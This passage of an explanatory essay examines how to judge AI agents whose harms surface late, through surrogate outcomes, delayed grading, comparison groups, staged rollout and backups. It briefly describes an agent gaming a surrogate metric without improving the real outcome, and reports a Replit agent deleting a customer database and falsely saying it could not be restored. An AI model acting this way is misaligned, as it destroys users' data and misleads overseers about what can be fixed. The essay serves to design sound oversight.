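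One cause is a direct effect that bypasses the surrogate. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* gives the example of a treatment with a long-term risk of lethal toxicity. Suppose the company uses free disk space on the server as a surrogate for avoiding losses over the next quarter. Deleting the logs frees space, which reduces expected losses from crashes by 3 points, but it also adds the 8-point expected loss from the audit calculated earlier. The company is 5 points worse off even though the surrogate improved.

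The paradox can also occur without any direct effect, if the treatment improves the surrogate in some cases but the surrogate affects the outcome in others. Suppose an agent frees 10 GB on each of nine idle servers but uses up the last 10 GB on a busy one. Average free space rises by 8 GB per server, and more free space never causes a crash, but the busy server crashes because it has run out of space.

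*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses the heart drugs as an example and warns that two common ways of validating a surrogate can't fully rule out the paradox. A strong correlation between the surrogate and the final outcome is therefore not enough, and an evaluator also has to know how the treatment works.

### Combining several early measurements

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines early measurements into a prediction of the late outcome. The method uses an experiment to estimate how a treatment affects the early measurements, and a second dataset to estimate how those measurements relate to the late outcome. Each person's surrogate index is the average late outcome among people in the second dataset with the same early measurements and background characteristics. The estimated long-term effect is the difference in the average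 index between the treated and untreated groups in the experiment.

In the simplest linear case, the estimate is

γ₁τ₁ + γ₂τ₂ + …,

where τ is the treatment's effect on each early measurement and γ is the weight of that measurement in predicting the late outcome. Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. If each extra point in maths predicts a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of graduating, and each extra point in reading predicts 0.25, the estimated effect on graduation is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 percentage points.

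The method requires three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness.** After accounting for known background characteristics, nothing else affects both who gets the treatment and how they do. Random assignment ensures this.
- **Surrogacy.** For people with the same early measurements and background, knowing who got the treatment would not help to predict the late outcome.
- **Comparability.** The early measurements predict the late outcome in the same way in both datasets.

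Surrogacy can fail even if the treatment works entirely through the early measurements. For instance, people with more free time use a website more both this week and next year. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that ignoring such hidden causes leads to overestimates of the long-term effect. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a version of the method for this situation.

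Athey and colleagues tested their method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California, where a randomised trial had followed 4,405 participants and a control group of 1,040 for nine years. They set aside Riverside's late results and tried to predict them from the early ones, using data on 13,725 people in three other places to learn how early and late results were related.

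| Method | Estimated effect on employment (percentage points) | Estimated effect on quarterly earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Actual results over nine years | 6.4 | $249 |
| Average effect over the first six quarters | 11.7 | $327 |
| Surrogate index from six quarters | 6.1 | $239 |
| Surrogate index from one quarter | 1.1 | $42 |

The six-quarter average was too high because the programme's effect faded. The index corrected for this after six quarters, although it was far too low when only one quarter of data was available.

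The result is impressive, but the index depends on assumptions, including surrogacy and comparability. In most uses of the method these two can't be tests because the experiment's late outcome is still missing, but here the researchers had that outcome and could test them. With six quarters of data, surrogacy passed the test for employment but comparability failed, although the discrepancy was only about 1 percentage point. Without the surrogacy assumption, the employment data were compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 percentage points, too wide a range to tell whether the programme helped.

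For the deleted logs, free space and uptime would violate surrogacy, because the deletion's effect on the audit doesn't go through either of them. A rehearsed audit would be a much better surrogate. On day 1, somebody could request twenty randomly chosen old records and note when the last copy of each will expire. Without the expiry dates, the rehearsal would miss the problem, because the company could still produce every record from its backup that day.

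### How often early results mislead

Large websites often face this problem because they run thousands of experiments a year and rarely have time to wait for long-term results. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined 200 experiments at Netflix. Conclusions from a surrogate index with 14 days of data matched those from direct measurement on day 63 about 95% of the time, but the index identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that the day-63 results supported launching. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a surrogate index with more than a month of data matched the effects on actual 18-month revenue, but policies chosen to maximise revenue in the first one to six months were not detectably better than the status quo.

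*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, with participants from 15 online platforms. Most thought that effects rarely change from good to bad over time. One exception was at Facebook, which turned off some of its penalties for low-quality content, such as clickbait, for a random group of users. After one month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

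Such reversals are rare, which is some reason to trust early results but weaker evidence about harm. Sigerson and colleagues note that teams usually stop obviously bad experiments early, so there are few long-term results for changes that started badly. A surrogate that works for one kind of change may fail for another. Most of this evidence is about users gradually reacting to a website, which is quite different from an auditor visiting once.

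A surrogate can also stop predicting the real outcome once people optimise for it. One participant described how a team might find that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, and then send users a notification every seven days. Day-7 activity would rise even if nobody stayed longer. An agent trained on a surrogate could likewise learn to raise it without improving the real outcome, so an evaluator should keep checking some of the agent's work against that outcome. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment.

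### Waiting before grading or paying

An evaluator without a good surrogate can delay grading. *Only Time Will Tell* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021) studies the equivalent problem for employers whose workers, such as loan officers, make decisions that take a long time to judge.

In their model, a worker chooses between a careful action and an easier, careless one. The employer can't see the choice, but receives signals over time, such as loan defaults. Each possible history of signals has a value

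L = 1 − P(history | careless) / P(history | careful).

A high L means the history is strong evidence of care. The highest L that any history can reach by time t, written I(t), never falls as t increases, because an employer who waits can ignore the later signals.

Suppose a careful cleanup leads to its first failure after 120 days on average and a careless one after 60, both with exponential delays. The best evidence of care is a record without failures, so

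I(t) = 1 − e^(−t/60) / e^(−t/120) = 1 − e^(−t/120).

This is 0.22 after 30 days and 0.78 after 180.

Delaying pay costs the employer more because workers value late pay less than employers do. If the pay is already high enough for the worker to accept the job, the best single payment date maximises e^(−Δr·t) I(t), where Δr is the worker's discount rate minus the employer's. In the example, the best date is about day 268 if Δr is 0.1% a day and about day 73 if it is 1%. If the employer has to offer more to attract the worker, the best contract may need two payments, one early and one late.

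In an example from the 2019 discussion paper of the same title, early success is evidence of carelessness. The careless action succeeds half the time in every period. With one choice of numbers, the careful action succeeds a third of the time in the first period and five ninths of the time in the second. The careful action then produces a failure followed by a success 37% of the time, compared with 25% for the careless action. It produces two successes 19% of the time, compared with 25% for the careless action. An employer who paid for early success would therefore encourage carelessness. Similarly, an agent that archives logs before deleting them may still be copying files when the completion test runs.

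The result that waiting never makes the evidence worse also applies to grading an AI agent, because that result depends only on which signals arrive. But the calculation of the best date doesn't apply, since nobody has to pay a language model extra for waiting. Waiting is instead a problem for the developer, because training takes longer, the agent may repeat the mistake on other servers in the meantime, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time a six-month grade arrives.

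A worker knows about the later payment when choosing how careful to be, but an AI model in training changes only when the developer uses a grade to update it. A grade that arrives after training can therefore improve only a later version. The economic model also has a single decision at the start, whereas an agent may take hundreds of actions, and a late grade doesn't show which one caused the harm.

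The idea is easier to apply to approving an agent. On day 0, the company could approve the agent for a few servers and allow it to work on more once the late results are in. *Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay* (2014), an earlier paper by the same economists, examines rules that make banks delay bonuses or reclaim them later. Like reclaiming a bonus, withdrawing an agent's approval responds to late evidence, but it does not recover any money.

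### Comparison groups

Even after a harm appears, people may not connect it with its cause. A doctor with 20 patients taking encainide or flecainide after a heart attack would have seen one or two die within 10 months, which is not surprising for such patients. The researchers recognised the harm because they could compare hundreds of treated patients with a placebo group.

A company with many servers could let the agent clean a random half of them and buy extra disks for the rest. If problems are equally common in both groups over the next few months, the cleanup is probably not causing them. Gemini 4 Argon used a similar comparison, between protected and unprotected customers, to find out why orders were falling in the simulated wholesale business.

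Detecting a small effect requires large groups. Suppose 3% of servers would have a serious problem within 90 days without the cleanup, and the cleanup raises this to 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 1,500 servers in each group. For a difference as large as the one in the heart trial, about 370 per group would be enough.

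The two groups also have to be separate. If all the servers share one log archive and the agent deletes files from it, both groups will fail their audits equally often, and the comparison will show no effect.

### Staged execution

Instead of cleaning 1,000 servers at once, the agent could clean ten, wait 30 days, and continue only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose the plan harms every server, after independent, exponentially distributed delays that average 60 days. A trial on one server would reveal the problem within 30 days only 39% of the time. With ten servers, the chance that at least one shows the harm in that time is 1 − 0.607¹⁰, or about 99%.

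The value of testing several servers depends heavily on whether their outcomes are independent. If the same auditor will check all ten servers on day 90, a 30-day trial will reveal nothing, and testing ten servers is no more informative than testing one. The trial would still limit the damage to ten servers, as long as the company waits until day 90 before continuing.

A company can also divide the work on a single server into stages. The agent could move the logs to cheaper storage on day 0, which frees the disk immediately, and delete them only after the audit. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* describes a similar arrangement at a cleaning-service client, where a second agent collects new records in a temporary area. If the agent finds signs that a good record might be overwritten, an employee gets a notification and can undo a mistake.

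### Keeping backups long enough

Detecting a harm is much less useful if nobody can still repair it. In the running example, the company keeps backups for 30 days, but the missing logs matter on day 90. To restore them, it has to keep a copy for at least 90 days plus the time it takes to notice the problem and recover the files. If that takes a week, the minimum is 97 days.

When harms take different amounts of time to surface, no fixed period covers every case. The table shows the share of harms that surface only after the backup has expired, assuming the delays follow an exponential distribution.

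| Backup kept for | Mean delay of 60 days | Mean delay of 365 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 61% | 92% |
| 90 days | 22% | 78% |
| 180 days | 5% | 61% |
| 365 days | 0.2% | 37% |

If the company kept backups for 30 days and harms took an average of 60 days to appear, it would lose the ability to restore files before most of the harms appeared. Finding no harm by day 30 is therefore a poor reason to let the last copy expire.

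Keeping every backup longer could be expensive, but the company could do this only for files that an agent has deleted or changed. It could also keep those backups until a particular event, such as the end of the audit. However, old copies can leak, and privacy rules may require the company to delete personal data.

People also need to know that a backup exists. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's database and told the customer that nobody could restore it. According to IT Brew, saved checkpoints could reverse the deletion, and Replit later made its agent search the documentation before answering questions about restoring data. Occasionally testing a restoration would guard against this mistake and against empty backup files.

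### Undoing an action or compensating for it

Restoring a backup does not undo every action. An executive at the data-security company Rubrik told IT Brew that bank transfers and actions outside a company's own systems are harder to undo than changes to files or databases. A company that cannot reverse such an action may still be able to compensate the people affected.

| Action | What the company can undo | What it can only compensate for |
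|---|---|---|
| Deleting logs that still have a backup | The loss of the files | Any request it could not answer in the meantime |
| Sending money to the wrong account | The transfer, if the recipient returns it | The loss, if the recipient refuses |
| Emailing confidential data to a stranger | Nothing, once the stranger has read it | The harm to the people concerned |
| Failing an audit because records are missing | Nothing, if no copy exists | The cost to its customers |

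Even a successful restoration can lose data. If an agent damages a customer database on day 0 and the company restores a copy from just before the damage on day 10, it loses ten days of new orders unless it saved them separately. A technology leader at the consultancy PwC suggested to IT Brew that a script that makes a change should also create an "undo file". The file describes the original state or the exact steps for reversing the change, so the company can repair one record without replacing the whole database.

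An agent can reasonably act first and let people check later if the company can reverse the action for longer than the harm is likely to take to surface. If the company could only compensate for the harm, someone should review the action beforehand. For example, if backups last 30 days and the audit is on day 90, someone should review the decision before the agent deletes the logs, even though an administrator could restore them the next morning.
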